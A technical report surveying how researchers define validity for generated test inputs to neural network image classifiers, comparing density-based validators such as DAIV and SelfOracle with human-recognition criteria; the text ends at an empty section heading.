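# Kinds of validity for generated neural network test inputs

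## Why test inputs for a neural network need a definition of validity

In software testing, a valid input is one that the program under test should be able to handle. A neural network's behaviour comes from training on examples, and nobody has written down which inputs it should handle. This has become a practical problem because of test input generators, which make new inputs for a trained network, usually searching for ones the network gets wrong. A failure is evidence against the network only if the input was a fair test, and researchers have used the word "valid" for at least four kinds of fairness: the input is likely under the training data, a person can recognise it as a member of some class, it keeps the label of the input from which it was generated, or it belongs to the conditions in which people will use the system. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that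 assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

### Preconditions

A function in ordinary software usually has a precondition, a requirement that its arguments must meet. For example, a routine that computes real square roots requires a number that is not negative. If it is called with −4, it raises an exception, and the tester learns that the input was at fault. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) contrasts this example with a network that classifies pictures of animals. Given a photograph of a car, the network returns the name of an animal. It raises no exception because it accepts any array of numbers that has the right shape.

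Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, describe the difference between ordinary software components and neural networks in terms of program structure. An ordinary component implements a specification S: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ ∪ {e}, where e is the error behaviour that invalid inputs should trigger. The specification splits ℝⁿ into a set V of valid inputs and a set of invalid ones. The code usually follows the same split, with a validation step that passes each input either to the functional logic or to an error handler. A network is a function ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ, and in practice none of its outputs corresponds to e. Developers could train a network to detect invalid inputs, but its structure would still not separate detection from classification, and much the same neurons would be active in both.

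Invalid inputs also affect how testers measure thoroughness. In ordinary software, testers count the statements or branches that their tests run, and an invalid input can add to that count only in the validation and error code. The corresponding measure for networks is neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. An invalid input can raise neuron coverage just as a valid one can, so a tester who aims for high coverage may collect invalid inputs. Developers then spend time sorting the reported failures by hand.

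A validation step for image inputs is hard to write. MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 handwritten digits that many testing papers use, stores each digit as a 28 × 28 grid of grey levels from 0 to 255, which allows 256⁷⁸⁴ different pictures, a number with 1,889 digits. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, point out that most random pictures look like static, and that no one can say clearly which regions of the space of possible pictures are meaningful to people. A square root function's precondition, that its input is not negative, follows from the mathematics, but a rule for "this picture shows some digit" would have to capture human recognition. Developers train classifiers because they cannot write such rules.

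PyTorch and TensorFlow, two popular libraries for building neural networks, check whether the arguments to their operations satisfy complex constraints. *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* (2026) uses these checks to train models that predict which arguments an operation will accept. The checks can reject a malformed array, but a well-formed array of random noise passes them.

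### Seeds and expected labels

Developers normally test a classifier on labelled examples held back from training. Labelling takes human time, though, and the held-back examples come from the same source as the training set, so anything rare or absent in the training set is also rare or absent in the test. A generator can produce more test inputs. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on coverage-guided testing and describes a common loop. The program picks an existing input, called a seed, from a pool, alters it, runs the network on the result and checks the answer. If the altered input exercises something new in the network, the program may keep it as a seed for later rounds. Researchers are still refining both these loops and generators built on generative models, as *FuzzInsight* (2026) and *Latent Regularization in Generative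 Test Input Generation* (2026) show.

Testers can check a network's answer only if they know the right one. Software engineers call the difficulty of knowing it the oracle problem. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) explains why the problem is acute for networks: if testers had a program that gave the correct label for any input, they would not need the network. Asking a person about every generated input is impractical, especially when a tool works as fast as *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reported, finding about one failure per second on a laptop.

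The usual workaround is to assume that an altered input keeps the label of the original. Dunn and colleagues formalize this using a seed s whose label is known, a function t that alters it by an amount p, and a similarity constraint d. The constraint must be strict enough that whenever d(p) is true, the altered input t(s, p) has the same correct label as s. The generator can then search for any p that satisfies d and makes the network's answer differ from the seed's label, and report the result as a failure without consulting anyone. The label assumed in this way is the expected label. In practice, d is something a computer can calculate, such as a distance, while the correct label depends on what people see. Whether satisfying d guarantees that the correct label stays the same is an empirical question, which the generator does not check.

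### Three families of generator

Riccio and Tonella sort generators by what they alter. The oldest family in their comparison changes pixels directly. DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and a seed that all of them put in the same class c. It picks one network j at random and adjusts the pixels by gradient ascent, following the slope of an objective in small steps, to increase

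sum over k ≠ j of F_k(x, c) − λ₁ F_j(x, c) + λ₂ a(x),

where F_k(x, c) is network k's confidence that x belongs to c, a(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The first two terms drive network j away from the others, and the third raises neuron coverage. Disagreement among the networks takes the place of a known label. For images, the tool permits only certain changes: making the whole picture lighter or darker by a uniform amount, covering one small rectangle, or adding tiny black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. DLFuzz, which Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, introduced a year later, needs only one network. It adds faint noise, keeps the changed image close to the original in Euclidean distance, and takes the network's own answer on the original as the expected one.

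A second family uses a generative model, a network that has learned to turn a short list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image resembling those in a data set. Searching over latent vectors avoids most of the static. Sinvad, by Kang and colleagues, uses a variational autoencoder, which pairs an encoder from images to latent vectors with a decoder that does the reverse. It encodes a seed image and adds random noise to make a population of slightly different vectors, which a genetic algorithm then recombines and mutates. A vector gets an infinitely bad score if its decoded image leaves the tested network's answer unchanged; the others score better the closer they are to the seed. Feature Perturbations, by Dunn and colleagues, instead uses a conditional generative adversarial network. Its generator takes a requested class as part of its input and is trained against a second network that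 learns to distinguish real images from artificial ones. The seed is therefore an artificial image, labeled with the requested class. The tool then alters the activations in the generator's early layers, which govern large features such as the shape and position of objects, and limits the total size of these alterations.

The third family edits a structured description of the input. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents one such tool, DeepJanus. For digits, a tracing program converts the bitmap into Bézier curves, each with a start point, an end point and two control points. DeepJanus shifts these points and redraws the curves on a 28 × 28 grid, so the strokes stay as smooth as pen strokes. For a simulated self-driving car, the description is a road whose centre line is a smooth curve through a few movable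 points, and the tool enforces rules such as not letting a road cross itself. An evolutionary search looks for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it does not. The method needs a good description to edit, which is feasible for digits and roads but much less so for photographs of arbitrary objects.

These tools all restrict their search, but they differ in what they treat as a fair input. DLFuzz limits pixel changes to protect the label. A generative model is meant to keep the image plausible, but a plausible image can show the wrong thing, since a path through latent space may lead from a well-drawn 5 to an equally well-drawn 6. Kang and colleagues print one image of their own that could be a 4 or a 9. In the DeepJanus paper, Riccio and Tonella even take it as a sign of quality if a classifier gets a 5 wrong only once the 5 has become unreadable or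 has turned into a 6.

Papers define validity differently. Pei and colleagues consider an image realistic if a camera could physically produce it. Dola and colleagues count an input as valid if it belongs to the distribution that the training examples represent. Riccio and Tonella, in their 2022 study, call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task. Two papers that both report a percentage of valid inputs may therefore have measured different things.

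### Notation and the four properties

To distinguish the meanings of validity, let s be a seed with a known label and x an input that a generator makes from s.

- f(x) is the class that the classifier returns. It is always a class.
- h(x) is the human labelling function: the class that people assign to x, or "none" if they recognise no member of any class in the task.
- p_train(x) is the probability density of x under the distribution that produced the training data.
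- p_op(x) is the density of x in actual use. It expresses the operational profile, the probability with which each kind of input occurs.
- O is the operational design domain, the written statement of the conditions under which a system is designed to function. The expression x ∈ O means that x belongs to those conditions.

The function h is an idealisation, because two people can disagree about a badly drawn digit. It differs in one respect from the oracle in the formalism of Dunn and colleagues, which assigns a correct class to every possible array. With that oracle even static has a right answer, and there is no way to express that an input should not have been in the test. The four properties are then:

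- Distributional validity: p_train(x) ≥ τ, for some chosen threshold τ.
- Semantic validity: h(x) ≠ none.
- Label preservation: h(x) = h(s).
- Operational relevance: x ∈ O.

Only the third condition involves the seed, so it cannot be checked from x alone. Density under p_train reflects the data developers collected, which can differ greatly from O, the inputs they built the system to handle, if they collected it hastily. Within O, p_op indicates how much a failure matters in use.

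A generator reports a failure when f(x) differs from the expected label, usually h(s). Testers hope to find true misclassifications, where h(x) and h(s) are the same class and f(x) is different.

### A handwritten 5 and four variants

In this hypothetical example, a company uses a classifier trained on MNIST to read digits from paper forms. Its software converts each scan into a light digit on a black background, as in the training data. The operational design domain covers forms filled in by hand and scanned on a working office scanner. The seed is a handwritten 5 that the network classifies correctly. A generator produces four variants, each with the expected label "5", and reports four failures because the network labels none of them "5".

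| Variant | Likely under the training data? | Recognisable as a digit? | Still a 5? | Within the conditions of use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey noise in the background | Seemingly not | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Brightened until almost white | Seemingly not | No | No | Seemingly not |
| Morphed into a clean 6 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Slightly slanted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A person can easily read the noisy 5, but the training images have black backgrounds with nothing like its grey. Whether it could occur in use depends on how much speckle a working scanner leaves. In the almost white picture the digit has disappeared, so no class is correct, and only a badly faulty scan would produce such an image. The 6 looks like the other 6s in the training set, and people write sixes on forms every day. If the network outputs "6", it is correct, but the generator records a failure because the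 expected label is still 5.

These three variants resemble images that Riccio and Tonella collected in 2022 from generators started on the digit 5. DeepXplore and DLFuzz often left backgrounds that were no longer black, DeepXplore's lighting change turned some seeds almost white, and the two latent-space tools sometimes produced a different digit. The slanted 5 is the clearest of the four cases. Many people write with a slant, the training set contains slanted digits, and a clerk would read this one easily, so misclassifying it looks like a fault in the network.

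## Distributional validity: is the input likely under the training data?

Distributional validity requires p_train(x) ≥ τ, but developers have only a finite sample from p_train, not the distribution itself. A validator therefore uses a second model, trained on that sample, to calculate a score s(x) as a proxy for log p_train(x). It accepts x if s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is now a chosen threshold on the score. Both the model and the threshold affect which inputs pass.

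### Why the training distribution might set the limit

Dola and colleagues argue from what training is supposed to achieve. Let N be the trained network, with S and V, as before, the specified function and the set of valid inputs. Developers want

Pr(N(x) = S(x) | x ∈ V) ≥ 1 − ε

for some small error ε. The requirement covers only inputs in V, which Dola and colleagues equate with the training distribution. On this view, a wrong answer to an input from elsewhere breaks no requirement. They add a statistical reason: where the density is low, the classifier had few training examples nearby, and nobody can vouch for its accuracy there.

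The idea is older than test generators. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) cite a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop for the proposal to run a density model beside a classifier and withhold the prediction when the density is too low. Dola and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for future work, in which a detector in front of the network returns an error for out-of-distribution inputs. Testers would then test the network only on inputs that the detector accepts, and test the detector on a wider range. Their definition of validity follows from the design of such a system, because the network never receives the inputs that the detector rejects. Without a detector, the network produces an output for every input it receives, and the argument for their definition is weaker if users will supply unlikely inputs.

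### DAIV: reconstruction probability and an anomaly set

Dola and colleagues built a validator that scores images with a variational autoencoder. Riccio and Tonella call it Distribution-Aware Input Validation (DAIV). Developers train the autoencoder on the same images as the classifier. Training aims to make the decoded image match the original and the latent vectors follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Scoring an image x then takes four steps.

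1. The encoder turns x into the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over latent vectors.
2. The program draws a latent vector z from that distribution.
3. From z, the decoder produces a mean and a variance for every pixel of the reconstructed image.
4. The program calculates how probable the original x is under those means and variances.

An and Cho proposed this score in 2015 and called it the reconstruction probability. Training fits the autoencoder only to the training data, so it usually reconstructs other images less well, and they get lower scores.

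DAIV's score is related to log p_train but does not estimate it. A variational autoencoder is trained to maximize a lower bound on the log density of x. This bound is the expected log probability of reconstructing x, minus a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution for x departs from the standard Gaussian. The score uses only the reconstruction term, so an image with a very unusual latent vector can score well if the decoder reconstructs it accurately.

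To set the threshold, the tester needs an anomaly set, a second data set whose images have the same size but show unrelated things. For MNIST, Dola and colleagues used FashionMNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes. For SVHN, which contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The program scores images from both sets, tries a range of thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure,

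F = 2PR / (P + R),

where the precision P is the share of rejected images that really come from the anomaly set, and the recall R is the share of the anomaly set that the validator rejects. The best threshold reached 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN. At the SVHN threshold, the validator rejected 2.4% of genuine house numbers and let through 6.2% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

These figures measure how well the validator separates digits from clothes, or house numbers from animals and vehicles. A generated test is usually a damaged digit, which belongs to neither group. Riccio and Tonella say the choice of anomaly set is critical because it affects the threshold, and warn that a set that overlaps with the training data will cause many false alarms.

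### SelfOracle: reconstruction error and a false-alarm rate

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, which monitors a self-driving car's camera images during a drive and raises an alarm so that a person or a backup system can take over before an accident. In a simulator, it predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead.

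SelfOracle also uses an autoencoder, but this one outputs a single reconstructed image x′. For an image with width W, height H and C colour channels, the reconstruction error is the mean squared difference,

d(x, x′) = (1/WHC) Σ (x[c][i,j] − x′[c][i,j])²,

where the sum runs over all channels and pixels. A low error corresponds to a high score, so s(x) = −d(x, x′).

The threshold comes from the training images alone. Stocco and Calzana assume that the error at each pixel is roughly normal, with a variance that differs from pixel to pixel. The sum of the squares then approximately follows a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers with a shape parameter α and a rate parameter β. They fit both parameters to the errors on the training images by maximum likelihood. The tester picks an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold is

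θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε),

where F is the fitted cumulative distribution. In their worked example, α is 15 and β is 392, which gives a mean error of about 0.038. A false-alarm rate of 1% puts θ at about 0.065. Riccio and Tonella, who used SelfOracle to filter generated tests, chose a rate of 0.01%, which with the same parameters would raise θ to about 0.086.

This procedure needs no anomaly set, but it also doesn't estimate how many bad inputs will pass, because a false-alarm rate covers only ordinary training images. The two validators can disagree widely. Riccio and Tonella found that SelfOracle accepted 99% of the images DeepXplore had made from SVHN seeds, while DAIV accepted 51%, although they had given both validators nearly the same autoencoder architecture.

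A tester who discards every input with a reconstruction error above θ may also discard the inputs most likely to reveal a failure. SelfOracle is useful as an alarm in a car because high reconstruction error often comes before a failure, and Stocco and Calzana added rain, snow, fog and darkness to the simulator to produce such conditions. Discarding heavy-rain inputs makes sense if the car is not meant to drive in heavy rain, but a tester cannot learn that from the reconstruction error.

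### DeepSVDD and other scores from features

DeepSVDD (deep support vector data description) scores an image without reconstructing it. It trains a network φ to map the training images to points near a fixed centre c in a feature space, by minimising the average of ‖φ(x) − c‖² over those images, usually with a penalty on large weights. The score of a new image is −‖φ(x) − c‖², and a tester can set the threshold at, say, the distance that 99% of held-back training images do not exceed.

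The objective has a degenerate solution in which φ maps every image to the centre c. Designers guard against it by fixing c in advance and leaving out bias terms, which would let a layer produce a constant output. Even then, φ is learned only from training images, and the objective does not require it to map unfamiliar images far from c.

The features of ordinary classifiers have the same weakness. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. They scored each picture by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre, which scales distance by the spread of the features. The AUROC, the probability that a random dog picture scores as farther away than a random picture from the training classes, was 0.537. Guessing would give 0.5. The network had learned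 to tell cats from trucks, and it could do that without learning features that distinguish cats from dogs.

Testers could avoid the second model by using the classifier's own confidence as the score. Li and colleagues show that this confuses uncertainty about the label with uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution. Some images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, contain objects from several classes, so a classifier should have low confidence in any one label even though the images come from the training distribution. When Li and colleagues used confidence to separate these images from images of classes outside ImageNet, the AUROC was only about 0.6. They found the reverse error in text. They took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which was 96.3% accurate on its own data, and set the confidence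 threshold to accept 95% of that data. More than nine in ten examples from two other collections of sentence pairs also passed. Low confidence would be an especially poor reason to reject generated tests, because many generators are designed to push inputs towards the boundary between two classes.

### The 2021 experiment

Dola and colleagues used DAIV to measure how many tests from existing generators lay outside the training distribution. They ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic on each of eight networks, four for MNIST and four for SVHN, with accuracies between 94.7% and 99.1%. DeepConcolic alternates between running the network on actual inputs and solving constraints to reach untested neurons. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 random seeds for each data set, while DeepConcolic started from a single seed and had a twelve-hour limit.

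On average, DAIV classified 42% of the generated tests as invalid, but the share varied widely. On the MNIST networks, DAIV rejected over 90% of the images in which DeepXplore had covered a rectangle, but under 1% of those to which it had added small black patches. DAIV rejected 94% of the images with changed brightness on one MNIST network, 63% on another and under 1% on the remaining two. It rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's tests on three MNIST networks, under 1% on the fourth, and 9% to 20% on the SVHN networks.

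DAIV rejected every test from DeepConcolic, although DeepConcolic has its own validity rule. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) counts a generated input t′ as valid if some input t with a known classification satisfies ‖t − t′‖ ≤ b, for a chosen distance b. An input can meet this rule and still be unlikely under a model of the training data, because a small change to a real digit can create a pattern that occurs nowhere in the training set.

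#### Effects on coverage

The most quoted figures concern LeNet-1, a small MNIST network with 52 neurons. The first valid tests generated by DeepXplore, up to 100 of them, activated 36 neurons, for a neuron coverage of 0.692. The same number of invalid tests activated 35. Together they activated 42, which raised coverage to 0.808.

The effect was much weaker on the SVHN networks, where adding the invalid tests from DeepXplore or DLFuzz raised neuron coverage by at most 0.6 percentage points. The gaps were larger under a finer measure, k-multisection coverage. For this measure, Dola and colleagues divided the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into 100 intervals and counted the intervals that the tests reached. On LeNet-4, another MNIST network, DeepXplore's valid tests reached 7.1% of the intervals, and all its tests together reached 62.4%. Across all the networks, tools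 and measures, invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones in 72% of the comparisons. Part of this may be due to group size, since the tables compare whole groups of tests and the invalid group was often larger.

#### Searching for likely inputs

Dola and colleagues also built the validator into the test generator DeepXplore. They added the reconstruction probability, multiplied by a weight λ, to the objective that DeepXplore increases by gradient ascent. The modified program kept an input only if it caused a failure and its score exceeded the threshold. From 200 seeds, this version produced 5.6 times as many valid tests as the original for the MNIST networks and 1.6 times as many for the SVHN networks. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

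However, the same autoencoder was used both to guide the search and to score its results. A search for high scores will also find any inputs whose scores are too high. These numbers show that the search worked efficiently by its own measure, but an independent check would be needed before treating that as an improvement in the tests.

#### A second density model

Dola and colleagues repeated the classification with PixelCNN++, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it and so gives an explicit probability for the whole image. They chose its thresholds in the same way, and it separated the data sets about as well as the autoencoder, with F-measures of 0.99 for MNIST and 0.92 for SVHN. Like the autoencoder, it rejected all of DeepConcolic's tests, but it rejected fewer of DeepXplore's.

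The two models agree almost perfectly on clothes and digits, but they differed sharply on DLFuzz's tests, which are digits with faint noise. PixelCNN++ rejected all of the MNIST tests, including those for the network on which the autoencoder had rejected under 1%. On SVHN, it rejected more than 60%, while the autoencoder rejected 9% to 20%. Dola and colleagues conclude that all three tools produce invalid tests under either model, but that the number depends on the model. The average of 42% therefore reflects one autoencoder and its thresholds as much as it reflects the generators.

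### Other data can score higher than the training data

Dola and colleagues chose MNIST and SVHN partly to avoid a known problem. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that a generative model can give higher density to a data set it wasn't trained on than to its own. For their main experiments, they used Glow, which converts an image into a Gaussian vector through a series of reversible steps, so it can compute the image's density exactly. They report density in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

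| Glow trained on | Evaluated on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST test images | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN test images | 2.389 |

A model trained only on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave SVHN's house numbers the higher density. The average gap was 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same ordering with variational autoencoders and with PixelCNN, the predecessor of PixelCNN++. Averaging five separately trained Glow models did not remove it. A Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 the higher density, which is why Dola and colleagues considered SVHN safe. However, *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) reports that a distribution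 mismatch makes SVHN misleading for models of this kind.

The explanation that Nalisnick and colleagues offer is statistical. Let p* be the training distribution, q the foreign one and p the model. If p* and q have the same mean x₀, a second-order approximation gives

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p*)},

where Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. In the simplified version of Glow that they analyse, the log density curves downwards around x₀, so the second derivatives are negative. A foreign data set with smaller variances then makes the whole expression positive. SVHN has roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 and varies less around them, so it lies inside the region where the model has put its density. Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude, but it also correctly predicts that greying an image, by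 moving its pixel values towards the middle of the range, will raise its density.

A test generator could therefore raise an image's score by lowering its contrast, even as the object becomes harder to see. DAIV's recipe would also cause problems for someone testing a clothing classifier. The two data sets would swap roles, with FashionMNIST as the training data and MNIST as the anomaly set. This is the pairing in the first two rows of the table, where the anomalies score higher by density.

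### High density is not the same as being typical

Nalisnick and colleagues also found that images of a single uniform colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model. No photograph in CIFAR-10 looks like that. A simpler distribution shows how the point with the highest density can be one that practically never occurs.

In a standard Gaussian distribution with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, the density at distance r from the origin is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so it is highest at the origin. But the volume at distance r grows in proportion to r⁷⁸³. The probability of finding a sample at that distance is proportional to the product of the two, which peaks at r = √783, or about 28. More than 99% of samples lie between 26 and 30. At distance 28, r²/2 is 392, so the density is lower than at the origin by a factor of e³⁹², about 10¹⁷⁰.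 If a validator accepts every input above a density threshold, any threshold low enough to accept a real sample will also accept the origin.

One response is to test whether the density of an input is close to the usual value, and to reject inputs that score too high as well as too low. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe this test, which builds on the notion of a typical set. For a single input, it accepts x if

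|H + log p(x)| ≤ δ,

where H is the entropy of the distribution, or the average of −log p, and δ is a tolerance. In the Gaussian example, this amounts to accepting points whose distance from the origin is close to 28, and it correctly excludes the origin.

The test still uses only one number, the distance from the origin. A vector with 28 in its first coordinate and 0 in the other 783 passes because its distance is 28, although a Gaussian coordinate practically never reaches 28 standard deviations. Li and colleagues point out that different notions of typicality can lead to very different decisions, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary. DAIV and SelfOracle do not test typicality. Both use a one-sided threshold, so an image cannot fail for being too easy to reconstruct.

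### Density depends on the coordinates

Better models would not remove every difficulty. Le Lan and Dinh assume a perfect density model and show that its values still depend on how someone has chosen to write the data down. If an invertible function f converts x into new coordinates, the density becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J_f(x)|,

where J_f is the matrix of derivatives of f. Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together.

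Which of two images has the higher density can depend on how brightness is stored, even when the image is a single pixel. Suppose the pixel's brightness x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. A bright value of 0.9 then has density 1.8 and a dark value of 0.1 has density 0.2, so the bright value is nine times as dense. If the same brightness is stored as z = x⁴, the derivative is 4x³, and the new density is 2x/(4x³) = 1/(2x²). This is about 0.62 for the bright value and 50 for the dark one, so the dark value is now 81 times as dense, although the images have not changed.

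Le Lan and Dinh prove that such reversals are always possible. Given a strictly positive density p on a convex set and almost any positive score s, they construct coordinates in which the density of every point x equals s(x). They change only one coordinate, replacing x_D with the integral of p/s along that axis. The Jacobian determinant of this change is p(x)/s(x), and dividing p(x) by it gives s(x). In a second proof, for two or more dimensions, they swap the densities of two chosen points without changing the overall distribution. The typicality test fails in the same way because it relies on the same densities.

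Validators may still work well enough in practice, because testers use pixels rather than coordinates chosen to fool a validator. Le Lan and Dinh accept that developers rarely tamper with inputs in this way, but they point out that pixel values already depend on decisions about camera sensors, image processing and downsampling, none of which anyone made with validity in mind. Their argument is also about continuous data, while stored images have a finite number of brightness levels. Relabelling those levels does not change their probabilities, though changing how finely the brightness scale is divided does. The proofs therefore leave open whether a given validator fails on MNIST, but they show that any agreement between density in pixel space and human expectations depends on an assumption about pixels, which testers have to check case by case.

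### Which alternative does the tester have in mind?

Li and colleagues object to density scores on more general grounds. A tester wants to know the probability that x came from some other source, p(OOD | x). By Bayes' rule, this depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), but a density model supplies only the denominator.

Their one-dimensional example has familiar data from a Gaussian centred on 0 and outsiders from a Gaussian centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct density model assigns low likelihood to both tails, although nearly all the outsiders are on the right, and its AUROC is about 0.86. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it describe the data badly, but it then assigns lower likelihood to points further right. This is the best possible ordering, and the AUROC rises to about 0.92. Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real data when they fitted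 Gaussian distributions to a network's features for ImageNet photographs. Detection of outsiders improved steadily as they deliberately made the fit worse.

Scoring by the ratio itself would also solve the coordinate problem, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same determinant. The tester must then specify the second distribution, and so state in advance what invalid inputs look like. DAIV uses an anomaly set to represent invalid inputs, but only to set the threshold. The score still comes from the autoencoder alone, so the anomaly set cannot change which of two images ranks higher.

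A related option is to train a classifier with an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that classifies keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as outsiders, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They consider the approach unrealistic for a field such as autonomous driving, where the unexpected inputs differ every time. Filtering generated tests may be easier, because a tester can inspect a particular generator's output and collect examples of its characteristic damage. However, a validator trained on those examples might not transfer to another generator.

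### A change of background and a change of class

Researchers divide departures from the training distribution into two kinds. Covariate shift changes the appearance of an input but preserves its label, as when typed digits replace handwritten ones or noise covers a photograph. Semantic shift introduces a class the network was never trained to recognise, such as aeroplanes for a classifier of cats and dogs. Both can lower the training density p_train(x), and a single threshold on that density does not distinguish between them.

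A tester will often want to treat unfamiliar inputs that have a correct answer differently from those that don't. For an MNIST classifier, a picture of a shirt has no correct answer, but a 5 on a grey background does. Developers who expect their network to cope with poor scans would want to know if it fails on the 5. Li and colleagues note that designers try to make networks insensitive to covariate shift, for example by building in a tolerance for objects that move across the picture. Training a network to give uncertain predictions on unfamiliar data can undermine this. When they trained one this way on a large set of outside images, its accuracy on covariate-shifted images dropped by more than 10%.

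The distinction also helps explain the conflicting results on DLFuzz. Dola and colleagues set their thresholds using clothes, animals and vehicles, which are semantic shifts from digits. They then applied them to digits with noise, covered rectangles and altered brightness, where most of the changes are at least meant to preserve the label. Thresholds that worked for the first kind of shift were not guaranteed to work for the second, and the two models disagreed. Riccio and Tonella found an extreme case when DeepJanus redrew coloured house numbers in black and white. DAIV accepted none of the images and SelfOracle accepted 1%, though people could still read many of them.

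## Semantic validity: would a person recognise the input as a member of some class?

DAIV and SelfOracle rejected the redrawn house numbers that people could still read, but these images meet the condition for semantic validity, h(x) ≠ none. The condition depends only on what people see in an image, not on how rare the image is in the training data.

Riccio and Tonella (2022) define a valid input as one that is "recognisable by human domain experts in the input domain", and add that a person must be able to "confidently assign a label" from that domain. The label can be any of the task's classes, so a clear 6 made from a 5 is valid. The photograph of a car is invalid for the animal classifier because "car" is not one of its classes, even though anyone can recognise a car.

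### A tiny region without a known border

In 2019 Shin Yoo, later a co-author of Sinvad, described the difficulty of finding such inputs as the semantic manifold problem. The full space contains every possible array of pixel values, and the manifold is the small region inside it that people find meaningful for the task. In this report's notation, the manifold is the set M = {x : h(x) ≠ none}.

M has a huge number of members but fills only a tiny fraction of the input space. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by up to 10 grey levels, on the scale from 0 to 255, adds a faint speckle that would hardly stop anyone from reading it. Each pixel then has between 11 and 21 possible values, depending on how close it is to black or white, so this one digit has at least 11⁷⁸⁴ readable variants, or more than 10⁸¹⁶. But even if all 70,000 digits in MNIST had 21⁷⁸⁴ variants each, together they would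 fill less than one part in 10⁸⁴⁶ of the space of 28 × 28 pictures. Random sampling will practically never hit this region, and it has too many members for a tester to list.

A score taken from the classifier may not lead to M either. Kang and colleagues searched for images with a chosen surprise score, which measures how far the network's neuron activations are from those on the training data. The program changed one number at a time and kept each change that brought the score closer to the target. Changing pixels directly produced an image that looked like static, while changing the latent vector of a variational autoencoder produced one that looked like a digit, although both matched the target about equally well. The researchers judged realism by eye because they considered human perception "the only true guide" here.

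### Realism

In a footnote, Riccio and Tonella distinguish validity from realism. A digitally altered photograph of a dog may look extremely unrealistic, but it remains valid for an animal classifier if people still recognise an animal in it. The photograph of the car is realistic but invalid.

Deleting unrealistic images leaves a tester with different tests than deleting unrecognisable ones, but papers sometimes confuse the two criteria. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), Maryam, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues tested recognition by asking people which class each image showed. Yet they say invalid images may not be worth a tester's time because they "cannot be observed in the real world", which is also true of many altered images of dogs that people can still recognise.

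The wording of a survey can cause the same confusion. Suppose a survey shows assessors a dog made of brushstrokes and offers "No real-world objects" as an answer. Assessors who ask themselves whether the image shows a dog will not choose it, but those who ask whether such a thing could exist might.

### Four choices that the definition leaves open

#### Who judges

The definition refers to domain experts, but Riccio and Tonella used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, to judge the images. They admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95%. Every survey included one image with an obvious answer, and they rejected answers from workers who got it wrong. These precautions select careful workers but do not test whether they know the subject.

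Who judges validity hardly matters for digits, since most adults recognise them easily. It matters more for ImageNet, whose classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog. Many people who can recognise a dog could not tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, but ImageNet has a separate class for each and no general class for "dog". A dog breeder and a crowd worker might therefore disagree about whether an image is valid. In their survey of coverage-guided testing, Guo and colleagues describe a third possibility, which is to have practitioners check that the inputs are semantically coherent and meet the requirements of their field.

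#### Which labels the survey offers

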